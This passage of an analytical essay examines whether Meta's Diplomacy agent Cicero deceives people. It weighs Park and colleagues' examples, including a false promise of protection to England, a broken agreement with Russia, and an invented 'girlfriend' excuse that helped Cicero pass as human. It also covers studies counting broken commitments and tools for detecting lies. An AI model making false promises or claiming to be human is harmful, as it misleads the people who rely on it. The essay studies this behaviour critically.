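The researchers removed the second condition by giving the honest agents a memory. One type refused all further contracts with a player who had broken one. This greatly reduced the deviators' advantage, though they could still come out ahead when there were few such agents. Another type, the "Sanctioning Agent", actively punished the offender for the rest of the game by maximizing

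*V*(own) − α · *V*(deviator),

where *V* is a player's probability of winning and α was set to 1. Such an agent will give up 2 percentage points of its own chances if this costs the deviator more than 2. When Sanctioning Agents outnumbered deviators, a deviator won much less often than they did.

Kramár and colleagues also tested how a deviator should adapt to six Sanctioning Agents. This "Learned Deviator" keeps every contract until the immediate gain from a violation is above one threshold and the others' ability to retaliate is below another. The second quantity is

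ψ = min(*V*(partner), 1 − *V*(self) − *V*(partner)),

where the partner is the strongest player with whom the deviator has a contract. The value is low if the partner is weak. It is also low if the partner is so strong that only it and the deviator still have much chance of winning, because that partner already has every reason to attack. For example, if the deviator has a 45% chance of winning and the partner 50%, ψ is only 5%.

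With the best thresholds, the Learned Deviator kept 99.8% of its peace contracts and 99.7% of its full contracts. In games where it broke one, it did so on average at turn 82 of 101 with peace contracts and turn 93 of 110 with full ones. It won slightly more than half of these games. Overall, it won only 1.7% more often than the Sanctioning Agents with peace contracts and 1.0% more often with full ones. The researchers note that people also sometimes keep their promises until a decisive moment late in the game.

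Cicero's decision rule can be compared with theirs, although Cicero made its promises in ordinary language and measured gains in points rather than chances of winning.

| Agent | When it breaks an agreement |
|---|---|
| Conditional Deviator | The gain is above zero |
| Cicero | The gain is above 0.003 times the logarithm of how much likelier the promised orders are |
| Learned Deviator | The gain is above one threshold and the others' ability to retaliate is below another |

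Cicero's rule is much closer to the Conditional Deviator's, but it adds a small penalty and does not assume that partners will keep their word. Cicero has no separate estimate of how a betrayed player will respond.

Sanctions did not make honesty fully stable, even among DeepMind's agents. Punishing one that breaks a contract puts an agent at a disadvantage, so it could gain by leaving the punishment to others. Sanctioning Agents could also gain slightly by breaking contracts themselves. Kramár and colleagues suggest that repeated games against the same opponents would strengthen the incentive to cooperate. Meta's league hid usernames, which ruled this out.

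## The charge of premeditated deception, 2023 to 2024

In August 2023, Park and colleagues accused Cicero of deception, which Meta's researchers had tried to prevent. They argue from the transcripts of its games that Cicero planned deceptions in advance, broke agreements and told outright lies. Cicero is the first example in their paper, which covers more than a dozen AI systems that they believe have learned to deceive. The journal Patterns published the paper on May 10, 2024. Live Science's *'Master of deception'* quotes Peter Park, the lead author, saying that Meta "failed to train its AI to win honestly".

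### A definition without beliefs or goals

Under a traditional definition, a liar believes that a statement is false and wants the listener to believe it. Nobody knows whether a program believes or wants anything, so Park and colleagues define deception as systematically leading others to believe false things in order to achieve "some outcome other than saying what is true". This definition requires only the listener to have beliefs. A program meets it if its behavior regularly leads to false beliefs and this serves some outcome, such as winning a game.

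This definition makes the case against Cicero hard to dismiss. If England trusts a false promise and leaves a coast undefended, it loses the same centers regardless of what happened inside the program. Park and colleagues argue that managing risk depends on whether people would call the same behavior deceptive in a human. On that view, Meta cannot answer the charge by explaining how the planner works.

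To meet the definition, the false beliefs must also arise regularly and help bring about the outcome. One false statement or a series of accidents is not enough. Park and colleagues go further in places, calling Cicero "an expert liar" and describing a commitment that it "never intended to keep". These are claims about intentions, so whether they are true depends on what Cicero was planning when it wrote.

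Park and colleagues also overstate Meta's claims. They quote Mike Lewis's statement that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab", but omit his next sentence, in which he says that Cicero sometimes changes its mind. They also write that Meta trained Cicero on a "truthful" subset of the human games. Meta trained only the network that labeled intents on that subset. The language model learned from the lies as well, which makes Cicero's false statements less surprising.

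### The promise to England

The most serious example comes from game 438141, in which Cicero played France against people. The exchange went as follows:

1. Cicero discussed an attack on the North Sea with Germany, asking which of them should move there.
2. It told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea.
3. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany to go ahead, adding that England thought it had French support.

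Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. They argue that a change of mind cannot explain it, because Cicero allied with England only after planning with Germany to betray England. Few players would look for another explanation if a person had sent these messages.

The order of the messages is weaker evidence of premeditation for Cicero than it would be for a person. A person who agrees on an attack and then promises to protect the victim presumably still has the attack in mind. Cicero recalculated its plan whenever it sent or received a message, and the new plan did not have to resemble the old one. At least three explanations fit the exchange.

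| What may have happened | Cicero's plan when it wrote to England | Evidence that would support this |
|---|---|---|
| The promise contradicted the plan | Attack | A log of Cicero's plans shows no defense of England at that moment |
| The plan changed to defense and back again | Defend England | The log shows the defense, and the planner often chooses it when rerun on the same conversations |
| The process writing to England had an outdated plan | Defend England, as calculated before the talks with Germany | The promise came within about half a minute of those talks |

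If the promise contradicted the plan, Park and colleagues are right that it was false from the start. The language model sometimes contradicted its intent, probably most often when the plan was hostile, and the filter for such contradictions missed about a third of them in Meta's test. A false promise would still be the language model's mistake, since the planner could not specify one. But the filter that removed strategically harmful messages could have made such a promise more likely to be sent, because England is easier to attack if it feels safe.

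The planner could plausibly change its plan twice within a few minutes, because it samples possible orders at random and a friendly message from England makes friendly orders more likely under the anchor policy. If, to use invented numbers, the planner chose the attack 70% of the time in this position and the defense 30%, it would choose attack, defense and attack in succession with a probability of 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.7, or about 15%. Even if such a sequence came up in only one turn in a hundred, it would occur about six times in 40 games of 16 turns, and anyone searching the transcripts for betrayals would be likely to notice it.

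Cicero ran its conversations separately, so it could have made England a promise based on an outdated plan. Bakhtin and colleagues report that generating a message took 10 to 30 seconds, and in that time Cicero could have dropped the plan after hearing from Germany. This would explain the example only if Cicero had been planning to defend England before it spoke to Germany.

None of these explanations makes the last message to Germany look honest. The language model's input included all of Cicero's conversations, and therefore the promise to England. A person who had sincerely changed plans could have withdrawn the promise at this point, but Cicero did not, and it told Germany about England's mistake. Park and colleagues are wrong to say that a change of mind cannot account for the exchange, but it would explain only how the promise came about. It would not excuse leaving England with a false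 belief that Cicero described in its own message to Germany.

### What the released records can settle

Anyone can read records of Cicero's games in ALLAN-DIP's *Diplomacy Cicero and Diplodocus*, a copy of Meta's published code, though they include only the conversations with players who agreed to their release. The description of the records does not mention the plans behind the messages. Without those plans, a transcript can show that Cicero's orders broke a promise, but not whether the promise matched its plan at the time. If the records include message times, these could at least show whether an outdated plan is a plausible explanation.

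Meta also released the trained networks, so a researcher could reconstruct some of the missing evidence by loading game 438141 up to the moment of the promise and running the planner many times. If the planner almost never chose to defend England, the promise was probably false when Cicero wrote it. It would be much more plausible that Cicero changed its plan afterward if the planner often chose the defense.

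A different test would directly address the claim that Cicero conspired to trick England. A researcher could delete Cicero's conversation with Germany and see whether it still offered England the same protection. If Cicero made the offer just as often, the offer did not depend on the plan to betray England. If it made the offer much less often, the accusation would be considerably stronger. Neither test would be exact, because Cicero's plans depended on all its conversations and some players may have withheld theirs. Park and colleagues based their argument on the transcripts and do not report rerunning Cicero.

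They also write that Cicero's repeated deception helped it win this game, which it finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. If these were supply centers and all 34 had owners, Cicero earned at least 51% of the points under the league's scoring (100/196, from 10 centers for Cicero and 4 for each of the others). Its average was 25.8%, so this was one of its better games. The result doesn't show that Cicero won because of deception, since it also gained a great deal from choosing good moves. Testing the effect of deception would require playing on from the same position with Cicero held to its promises.

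### The demilitarized zone and the attack on Russia

In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to create a demilitarized zone, then soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. Park and colleagues call this a betrayal, not a premeditated deception. A change of plan after the agreement easily explains it.

Cicero may also never have had a plan that covered the agreement. A demilitarized zone is normally meant to last for several turns, but the planner looked at only one. A promise to keep the zone empty was therefore consistent with the intent as long as this turn's orders stayed out of it. Human players also often discuss such zones, so the language model could suggest one by imitating them, without calculating how long Cicero would benefit from respecting it.

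Cicero proposed an attack to Germany, but it broke its commitment only if its orders later sent a unit into the zone. The paper's account stops at the proposal. The orders in the game record could show whether a unit entered the zone, but not what Cicero was planning in the North Sea.

For another betrayal, Park and colleagues rely on an account that someone else published in 2022. Cicero, playing Austria, had a non-aggression agreement with the person playing Russia but attacked anyway. When Russia asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to take the guaranteed gains in Turkey and then betray it.

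Park and colleagues present this answer as Cicero explaining its deception. Taken literally, though, it explains that Austria changed plans and struck first because it expected an attack. It is also poor evidence of what the planner had calculated. An intent contains orders but no reasons, so the language model wrote what a person in Austria's position might have written.

The planner may really have predicted that Russia would attack. It allowed for players who would gain by breaking an agreement, and its forecast for Russia just before Austria's attack would show the probability it gave to this. Without that forecast, Cicero's answer supports neither the charge that the agreement was a trick nor the defense that it was sincere. It would also help to know when the two players made the agreement, because if they made it several years earlier in the game, Cicero's plan at the time of the attack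 would have had little to do with it.

The exchange resembles those in the filmed game in which one person knowingly played Russia against six copies of Cicero. If it comes from that game, this player, at least, knew that Austria was a program.

### The girlfriend excuse

In the fourth example, the computers running Cicero failed for ten minutes during a game. When it returned, a player asked where it had been, and Cicero wrote that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues credit the story to Dinan, apparently Emily Dinan, one of Cicero's lead authors. They call the message a "bald-faced lie" and suggest that it may have helped Cicero by making the player trust it more as a human. In an appendix, they go further and attribute the message to a goal of winning by building trust.

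No change of plan could make this statement true. Cicero most likely copied the kind of thing people write. The language model had no information about the failure, and a phone call is an ordinary excuse for ten minutes of silence. Bakhtin and colleagues found that the model tended to invent details about its personal life. They blocked a list of expressions to reduce this, but the list evidently didn't catch the mention of a girlfriend.

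Park and colleagues' survey has a category, "imitation", that fits Cicero's invented excuses better than strategic lying does. It covers language models that repeat falsehoods they learned from human text. Someone could test the two explanations by asking Cicero the same question in many positions, including some where the other player's trust could no longer affect the score. If Cicero invented excuses just as often in those positions, a wish to gain an advantage would not help explain them.

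The excuse did support the false belief that Cicero was a person, which mattered because Meta's experiment tested whether it could pass as one. The researchers did not write the excuse, but they had set up games in which a truthful answer about a computer failure would have spoiled the test.

### Replies to the charge

Meta responded that Cicero was a research project, trained only to play Diplomacy. This is a reasonable answer to the fear that Cicero itself might deceive people elsewhere, but it doesn't address the complaint that Meta had overstated the program's honesty.

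A reader commenting on *On the Diplomacy AI* thought the word "deception" hardly applied to Cicero. The reader compared it to a computer player in the strategy game Civilization that sometimes rolls a die and attacks despite a peace treaty, and argued that both behaviors are too far removed from real life to matter. The comparison works for breaking a treaty, but Cicero also wrote persuasive messages to people who thought it was human.

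Another reply is that deception is part of the game. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study claims current AI systems are already capable of tricking and manipulating* (2024), Michael Rovatsos, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Edinburgh, compares backstabbing in Diplomacy to bluffing in poker. Rovatsos objects to words such as "betrayal" for programs that have no concept of deception and use whatever options improve their results. In this view, designers can prevent such behavior only by removing the option.

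Rovatsos adds that people should know that the AI they are playing can bluff. The league's players knew that any opponent might lie, but not that one opponent was a program, so Meta's experiment only partly met this condition. The rules are also a better defense of Cicero's play than of Meta's claims about it. If a poker company advertised that its program never bluffed, it could not defend a bluff by pointing out that poker allows bluffing.

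Daniel Chávez Heras, a lecturer in digital culture at King's College London, puts more of the responsibility on the designers. According to Chávez Heras, Park and colleagues chose a narrow definition of deception that leaves out the people who give a system its goals. Chávez Heras argues that a system that optimizes its performance in a setting that rewards deceit is doing what it is supposed to do, and finds it more surprising that the designers did not foresee this or did not want to. Chávez Heras asks which is more deceptive, a program trained to excel at such games or a company that tried to persuade people it wouldn't lie to win.

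This criticism is fair when applied to Lewis's statement that "all its messages correspond to actions it currently plans to take", but Meta's paper was more careful and acknowledged some contradictions.

A stronger objection to the charge is statistical. Cicero sent 5,277 messages in the league, and Park and colleagues chose their examples because the messages looked deceptive. In Meta's test of an early version, about 0.9% of the messages that passed the contradiction filter still contradicted the plan. At that rate, the league games would contain about 48 such messages, or slightly more than one per game. The estimate is rough, since the test included only 20 contradictions. Even if every false statement were an accident, a careful search would find dozens of them, and changes of plan would add more. A list of examples therefore cannot show that Cicero made false statements more often when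 they were useful.

### Does it matter whether the plan changed?

Park and colleagues can reply that England was misled either way. Meta's answer depends on comparing each message with Cicero's plan at the moment it was written, but a promise is useful to the listener because it limits what the speaker will do later. England had to submit orders at the end of the turn and could hardly rely on a plan that might change with the next message. If a person reversed their plans several times in five minutes and never told anyone, other players would soon stop caring whether each promise had been sincere.

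Ordinary standards allow for a change of mind. Someone who agrees to share an apartment and then gets a job in another city may break the agreement without having lied. People judge that person partly by whether something important changed and partly by how soon the other tenant was told. Cicero could abandon a promise because a random sample of orders came out differently, and it had no procedure for warning the player who was relying on the promise. Calling this "changing its mind" makes it sound more like an excusable human decision than it was.

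*Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes a middle position, concluding that Cicero can definitely withhold information and "can kind of lie". A participant in another online discussion, *There doesn't need to be a deception module or a deception neuron*, calls Cicero's behavior unintentional deception, caused by a very weak model of itself. The participant argues that a program able to predict its own later choices would stop making promises it was going to break, but expects intentional deception to replace the unintentional kind, because playing Diplomacy as well as possible requires some. Even if it does, the amount could be very small. In DeepMind's experiments with formal contracts, the agent that had learned when to break agreements still kept more than 99% of them.

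The cause also determines the fix, even though the effect on the deceived player is the same. If the plan changed after a sincere promise, Cicero could be made to warn the other player or be penalized more heavily for breaking its word. Neither would help if the language model had contradicted the plan from the start, which would call for better training on hostile plans or a stricter filter. A program that selected false messages because they worked would need a different rule for selecting messages.

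### Broken promises, functional deception and intent

Cicero did break promises. Austria's attack on Russia is a clear case if the published account is accurate, and MetaAI_Official acknowledged that Cicero did not always follow through on what it had discussed. These examples do not show how often this happened. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* later found Cicero less deceptive than the people it played.

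Deception in Park and colleagues' sense is harder to establish, because the false beliefs must be systematic and must serve an outcome. Cicero's design provides some support for the second requirement. Bakhtin and colleagues describe a situation very like the one in the North Sea, in which Cicero and an ally prepare to attack a third player. Since the third player does not know about the attack, the planner left the conversation with the ally out when it predicted the third player's moves. If Cicero had promised England protection, the planner would take that promise into account when predicting England's moves, and could rate an attack more highly as a result. Cicero could then benefit from a false belief that its own message had created.

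Cicero's training provides less support for the charge. Park and colleagues argue that deception is especially likely to emerge when developers train a system to win social games, and Park told the press that Cicero "had learned to be a master of deception". But the self-play that taught Cicero to win involved no messages, and the language model learned only to imitate people. Training never rewarded a false message for leading to a better result. Any lying Cicero learned came from human players, and any link between its false statements and its score arose during play.

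The North Sea exchange still looks like a single case of functional deception, since Cicero left England with a false belief while encouraging Germany to attack. Park and colleagues do not make the comparison needed to show a systematic pattern, between how often Cicero gave false reassurance before attacking a player and how often it made equally false statements when it had nothing to gain.

The evidence for an intent to deceive is weaker still. Park and colleagues use functionalism, the philosophical view that a belief or desire is whatever plays the right role in producing behavior, to argue that some AI systems may have beliefs and desires. Cicero is an unusually good subject for this argument because its designers gave it an explicit plan and an explicit measure of success. But the plan consisted of orders and could not include an aim such as making England feel safe, and the planner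 did not consider how a message would affect relations in later turns.

The closest thing Cicero had to an aim to deceive was the filter that estimated how each message would change the recipient's moves. Bakhtin and colleagues designed it so that messages could affect the result only through what the recipient believed, and a deliberate liar has to think about messages the same way. But the filter only removed the worst of the candidate messages, which the language model had written based on Cicero's real plan. It could favor a false reassurance that was already among the candidates, but that is very different from inventing an alliance in order to betray it.

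## Broken commitments counted in 24 games with people

Park and colleagues collected examples of Cicero breaking its word, but these could not show how often it did so. To find out, Wichayaporn Wongkamjan of the University of Maryland and eight colleagues ran new games and compared what players promised with what they ordered. They presented the results in August 2024 as *More Victories, Less Cooperation*.

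Each of the 24 games had two to four human players. The researchers recruited them on Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for about three hours. Copies of Cicero filled the other seats, so across all the games people held 69 seats and Cicero held 99. A game usually ended after 14 rounds of movement, or seven game years, with ten minutes of negotiation before each round. Unlike the players in Meta's league, these people knew that a program was taking part.

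Before each round of talks, people entered the orders they planned to give. They marked each message they sent as truthful, neutral or a lie, and each message they received as truthful or a lie. They also guessed which of their rivals were programs. The researchers logged Cicero's intents. The games produced 27,665 messages, 20,270 of them from Cicero. Cicero wrote about 205 messages per seat, compared with 107 for people.

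### Turning messages into orders

A program can easily compare two sets of orders, but a promise in English must first be converted into an order. The researchers used Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), a notation that records who does what to whom in a sentence. Annotators applied it to 8,878 utterances from earlier human games. Half of these, such as "Lemme think about your idea", contained nothing about moves. Most of the others left out information that players could see on the map, such as a unit's location, and only 598 were complete.

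The researchers trained a parser on these examples to convert new messages into AMR. SMATCH, a standard score out of 100, measures how much a parser's output overlaps with an annotator's. Training on Diplomacy messages raised the score from 22.8 to 61.9. It reached 66.6 after the researchers also gave the parser the names of the sender and recipient, replaced pronouns with country names, and spelled out abbreviated provinces.

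In the paper's main example, England suggests that Germany move a fleet from the Skagerrak to Sweden and offers to support it. Germany agrees, which counts as a commitment to give that order. If Germany's final orders don't include the move, the program records a broken commitment, whatever the reason. Germany may have planned all along to attack Norway, or it may have sent the fleet to Denmark to counter a French threat without telling England.

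### Broken commitments and suspected lies

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Share of messages | Share the recipients thought were lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to people | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% | 14.4% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.58% | not applicable |
| People to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% | not applicable |
| People to people | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% | 7.1% |

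Per message, Cicero broke commitments to people half as often as people broke commitments to each other, but people suspected its messages twice as often. In a survey after the games, 45% of respondents agreed that the human players had communicated transparently, while only 17% agreed that the AI players had.

These suspicions are poor evidence of lying. People admitted to 45 lies in their messages to one another, and the recipients caught five of them. Recipients distrusted 7.1% of these messages, so distrusting the same share at random would have caught about three of the lies. Some of the distrust of Cicero may still have been justified, because a player can mislead others without breaking a promise about a specific move.

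People also admitted to telling Cicero 273 lies. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* gives lie rates of 3.7% to Cicero and 0.6% to people, but both are shares of all the messages that people sent. As shares of the messages sent to each kind of recipient, the rates are 5.3% and 2.0%. People were therefore between two and three times as likely to lie to Cicero, rather than six times as the paper's rates imply. The researchers suggest that people lied to Cicero more because they believed it did not hold grudges.

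### Per message, per player or per promise

Cicero's low rate is partly due to how much it wrote. It broke 130 commitments over 99 seats, or 1.3 per seat, and people broke 98 over 69 seats, or 1.4 per seat. Across about 270 pairings of a person with a copy of Cicero, Cicero broke one commitment to the person for every five pairings. People broke about one commitment to each other for every four pairings, counting each direction separately. Someone who negotiated with Cicero for a whole game could expect nearly as many broken commitments from it as from another person.

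The study does not report the share of promises that Cicero broke, which would be more useful to a player deciding whether to believe one. The annotated utterances allow a rough estimate. About 7% of them described an action completely, and 50% contained at least something about the game. If 7% to 50% of Cicero's messages to people contained a commitment, it broke 1.5% to 11% of its commitments. For people's messages to one another, the same calculation gives 3% to 23%.

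*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) reports that general-purpose language models broke 35% to 51% of their promises in games against each other. Those models may be less reliable than Cicero, but comparing these rates with Cicero's 0.76% would greatly exaggerate the difference, because Cicero's figure is a percentage of messages rather than promises.

### How accurate the detector was

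Experts checked the detector's output on 4,792 messages.

| | Experts saw a lie | Experts saw no lie |
|---|---|---|
| Detector found a broken commitment | 20 | 19 |
| Detector found none | 8 | 4,745 |

Of the detector's 39 findings, 20 were correct, a precision of 51%. It detected 20 of the 28 real cases, a recall of 71%. With so few cases, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 66%, and the true recall from 53% to 85%.

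One false alarm came from a conditional promise. Turkey wanted Italy to retreat from Serbia to Budapest, and Italy agreed to do so if dislodged. The parser read this as a promise to move to Serbia. It also sometimes output a made-up move when a player answered only "Sure".

The detector reported 39 cases in the test, and the experts found 28. If such errors were equally common for everyone, the real totals would be about 72% of the reported ones. Cicero's rate toward people would fall to about 0.55% and the rate between people to 1.1%, so Cicero would still break commitments half as often per message. But the test pooled people's messages with Cicero's, and the difference would disappear if the detector was right twice as often about Cicero as about people. It could be, because Cicero wrote its messages from specific orders, while people may have given more of the short or conditional answers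 that confused the parser.

The number of cases is also small. If every message were independent, a difference this large would rarely arise by chance, but one player who often broke commitments could account for several of the 35 broken commitments between people. The study is reasonable evidence that Cicero was no less reliable than the people it played, but weaker evidence that it was twice as reliable.

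### Why the count does not settle the charge of deception

The detector looks for specific orders and checks only one message back for what a player has agreed to. In one game, a person playing Italy deceived Turkey by agreeing to work together against Austria. The detector missed this because the agreement didn't include a specific move. It also missed a German move into the Ruhr after a long conversation in which France and Germany had agreed to demilitarize their border.

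Much of the lying in Diplomacy isn't about moves. In an older collection of 12 human games, players marked 842 of their own messages as lies. Some of the same researchers later sorted these lies and found that only 286, about a third, concerned moves. In the 24 new games, people admitted to 318 lies, but the detector found only 98 broken commitments by people. Cicero couldn't mark its own messages as lies, so broken commitments are the only measure available for both Cicero and people.

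The detector would probably have missed most of the examples that Park and colleagues published. Cicero's promise to defend England depended on someone invading the North Sea, its agreement with Russia was a general promise not to attack, and the girlfriend excuse had nothing to do with moves. The detector can catch a violation of a demilitarized zone if the agreement names a province and a unit enters it that turn. In the new games, it caught France moving into Burgundy after agreeing to keep the province clear.

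A low count therefore doesn't refute the published examples, and the 53 broken commitments to people don't confirm that Cicero meant to deceive anyone. In each case, Cicero could have contradicted its plan, changed its plan later, or had its message parsed incorrectly. Messages from people are similarly ambiguous. In a sample from four games, experts judged 16 of them to be lies, but the senders had marked 13 of those as truthful. The player who moved into Burgundy was one of these senders, and may have changed plans.

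Cicero's logged intents could help to distinguish cases where it changed its plan after sending a message from cases where the message contradicted its plan. The researchers used the intents to measure persuasion and did not publish this comparison.

A low rate of broken commitments does not mean that the deception did little harm. Markus Zijlstra, the Diplomacy expert who helped develop Cicero, points out in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that lying "has to be done sparingly to be effective", because each lie makes the other player less trusting. The Learned Deviator that Kramár and colleagues tested also profited from breaking very few contracts.

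### Persuasion

To measure persuasion, the researchers looked for orders that a player had not originally planned but gave after another player suggested them. This detector was more accurate, with a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.72. About 8% of messages were attempts to persuade, for both people and Cicero.

| Who tried to persuade whom | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| People, other people | 21.1% |
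| Cicero, people | 10.9% |
| People, Cicero | 8.6% |
| Cicero, other copies of Cicero | 7.0% |

Cicero's attempts with people succeeded only half as often as people's attempts with one another, but it made more of them, so the difference is smaller over a whole game. The published rates imply that Cicero had about 60 successes in roughly 270 pairings with people, or 0.22 per pairing, compared with about 0.27 per pairing between people.

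Some people may have rejected Cicero's suggestions because they suspected it was a program. The figures don't measure how persuasive its messages would have been to people who thought a person wrote them, as players in Meta's league did.

Jonathan May, one of the researchers, took a harsher view in *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (Lee, 2024), a news story from his university. He called Cicero's messages "garbage" that does not reflect what Cicero is actually doing. The study does not support this as a general description. If Cicero's messages had nothing to do with its moves, the detector should have found far more than 53 broken commitments in nearly 7,000 messages to people. May's remark that Cicero hardly reacts to what others say fits the results better, since people persuaded it much less often than they persuaded one another.

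### Recognizing the program

The researchers also concluded that people could reliably identify Cicero. They measured this with an F-score, which combines the share of a player's accusations that are correct with the share of programs the player identifies. The average score rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end of the game, and even people playing against Cicero for the first time reached 0.77.

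These scores are less impressive than they look, because most of the players were programs. In a game with three people, four of each person's six rivals are copies of Cicero. Someone who says all six are programs is right about two thirds of them and finds every program, which gives an F-score of 0.80. This is comparable to the published scores if they measure how well people picked out Cicero, as the description suggests. The scores may therefore have risen during the game partly because people realized how many programs they were facing. In the survey, only 29% agreed that they could identify all the AIs.

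### Twenty wins with 59% of the seats

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, counting a win by any of the three to five copies of it in each game. The researchers take this as strong evidence of "super-human strategy", but Cicero held 59% of the seats and would have won about 14 games if everyone had played equally well.

| | Seats | Wins | Wins per seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 99 | 20 | 20% |
| People | 69 | 4 | 6% |

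If Cicero and the people had been equally strong, Cicero would have had 20 or more wins only about 1% of the time, so it was very probably stronger than the people in these games. The average numbers of supply centers at the end also support this. As Austria, copies of Cicero finished with an average of 7.9 centers and people with 1.0. For Turkey the averages were 6.9 and 1.1, while for Italy they were nearly equal, at 4.1 and 3.9. People played France, the strongest power, most often (14 times) and did best with it, so an unlucky choice of countries doesn't explain their results.

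"Superhuman" usually means better than the best people, as in chess. The researchers write that Cicero beat top players, but the published results don't separate those players from the rest. The design also couldn't show how much stronger Cicero was. Several copies of Cicero played in each game and only one player can win, so even if Cicero had won all 24 games, its win rate per seat would have been 24%. People also had to negotiate with these copies, which shared the same planner and the same expectations about how others would play, and so may coordinate better than equally strong strangers.

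A smaller set of games in the same format gave a less decisive result. In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) ran 12 games in which people held 41 seats and Cicero held 43. Cicero won eight games. If it and the people had been equally skilled, it would have had more than a 20% chance of winning at least that many. Some of the people were complete beginners, which made winning easier for Cicero, but on randomly chosen turns people received advice from another copy of Cicero, which made it harder.

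People accepted Cicero's suggested moves more often than its suggested messages. Beginners accepted 32.6% of the suggested sets of moves and 6.3% of the suggested messages, while experienced players accepted 6.4% and 3.4%. Players gained slightly more centers when they received advice on moves, and the most when they received both kinds of advice. They did slightly worse when they received advice only on messages.

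### Games among copies of Cicero

To test whether Cicero needs language to win, the researchers for *More Victories, Less Cooperation* ran 180 games among seven copies of it. In each game, four copies played in silence, and the other three could communicate in one of three ways:

- In 60 games they sent ordinary messages.
- In another 60 they could send only messages that the parser could read as game actions.
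- In the last 60 they sent random messages taken from old games, which imitated conversation but had no useful content.

Players did best when they sent messages about game actions, but they finished only 0.2 centers ahead of players who sent random messages (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Playing France instead of Russia, the middling power, added 2.8 centers (2.0 to 3.6). The researchers conclude that tactics, not communication, drive Cicero's performance.

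The comparison with France mostly reflects uneven starting positions, which would affect any player. The interval for language is more relevant. It includes gains of up to 0.9 centers, nearly a fifth of the average player's 4.9. Each copy could also talk to only two of its six rivals, which limited what it could gain by talking.

These games provide little evidence about the value of Cicero's messages to people, because copies of Cicero are unusually hard to persuade, as Meta's simulations had already suggested. The researchers planned five to ten more games with people in which Cicero could send only messages about moves. Those games would test the value of its messages better, especially if they also included a version of Cicero that sent none.

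### Programs that look for lies

Most later work on detecting deception in Diplomacy uses the older collection of 17,289 messages from 12 human games. The senders labeled fewer than 5% of these messages as lies, so a program that calls every message truthful is right more than 95% of the time even though it detects no lies.

In *LLMs are Superior Feedback Providers* (2024), Banerjee, Zhu and colleagues asked GPT-3 to find the lies in 915 messages from one game. GPT-4 then commented on the answers and revised them, without being told which were correct. The F-score for lies was about 0.30, compared with 0.25 for the people who had received the messages and 0.32 for a network trained on labeled lies. These experiments date from 2023, and much more capable models have appeared since.

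In *PU-Lie*, Kuwar, Maurya and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier with only 1,345 parameters on top of an existing language model. The classifier treats messages without a lie label as uncertain rather than truthful. Its average F-score for lies and truthful messages was 0.60, the best of the seven methods they compared. A program that calls every message truthful would score about 0.49.

Text alone may not contain enough evidence to detect a lie, since a good lie reads like an honest offer. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore used Cicero's value function in a detector, CTRL-D, to check whether an offer was too good to be true. Suppose Germany asks France to move an army out of Burgundy and promises to stay out itself. CTRL-D calculates three quantities. In the formulas, *u* is a player's expected score, and France's orders are listed before Germany's.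 The scores are invented.

| Quantity | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bait: France's gain from accepting if Germany keeps its word | *u*(France; accept, keep) − *u*(France; refuse, keep) | 18% − 15% = 3 points |
| Switch: France's loss if it accepts and Germany breaks its word | *u*(France; accept, keep) − *u*(France; accept, break) | 18% − 9% = 9 points |
| Edge: Germany's gain from France's acceptance if Germany breaks its word | *u*(Germany; accept, break) − *u*(Germany; refuse, break) | 20% − 16% = 4 points |

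A classifier combines these quantities with the text of the message. The researchers tested it on 1,000 messages, 80 of which were lies.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, a general language model, judging each message | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1, comparing proposed orders with Cicero's predictions | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Earlier network trained on labeled lies | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| CTRL-D | 0.95 | 0.24 |

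CTRL-D found 19 of the lies and raised one false alarm. Llama's own judgments were of little use because it labeled 45.5% of all messages as lies. Of the 61 lies CTRL-D missed, 41 contained no proposal that the parser could turn into orders, so the detector has the same weakness as the earlier count of broken commitments.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran CTRL-D on Meta's much larger collection of games, which includes messages from both people and Cicero. CTRL-D flagged 1.4% of the messages, and reviewers who compared the flagged promises with the senders' orders confirmed 73% of the flags. The researchers do not report separate results for Cicero, so this test gives no new estimate of how often Cicero deceived people.

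CTRL-D's one false alarm in the smaller test was an offer from Germany to Russia. Germany could have gained by betraying Russia but kept its promise. The three quantities measure how tempting a betrayal would be, and in Diplomacy an honest ally often has the same temptation as a liar.

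## General-purpose language models at the same board, 2025 and 2026

Cicero's designers trained about twenty networks just to play Diplomacy. A general chat model can play with no special training if a separate program describes the board in words and converts the model's answers into orders. *Welfare Diplomacy* introduced such players in 2023, in a variant that rewards spending on domestic welfare as well as conquest. They achieved high total welfare, but other players could exploit them. By 2025, researchers were running such models in the ordinary game, with negotiation.

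### How a chat model plays without training

Duffy and colleagues built a harness, the software that connects a language model to the game. Each turn, it gives the model a text listing every unit and the owner of every supply center. For each region the model holds, the text adds the neighboring regions, the nearest foreign units, and the nearest centers to capture with a route to each. The model also receives recent orders, its own private diary, and the label it last gave each rival, on a five-step scale from "enemy" to "ally". A turn then has four steps:

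1. In each of three rounds, all the players write messages at the same time, either to one rival or to everyone.
2. The model summarizes the talks in its diary, noting which agreed moves it intends to make, and updates its labels.
3. It receives a list of legal orders, writes out its reasoning and gives an order for each unit.
4. If an answer is late or invalid, the harness asks again, and if that fails too, the unit holds.

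The model looks ahead only through its own reasoning, without a planner to simulate the turn or a value function to rate the resulting position.

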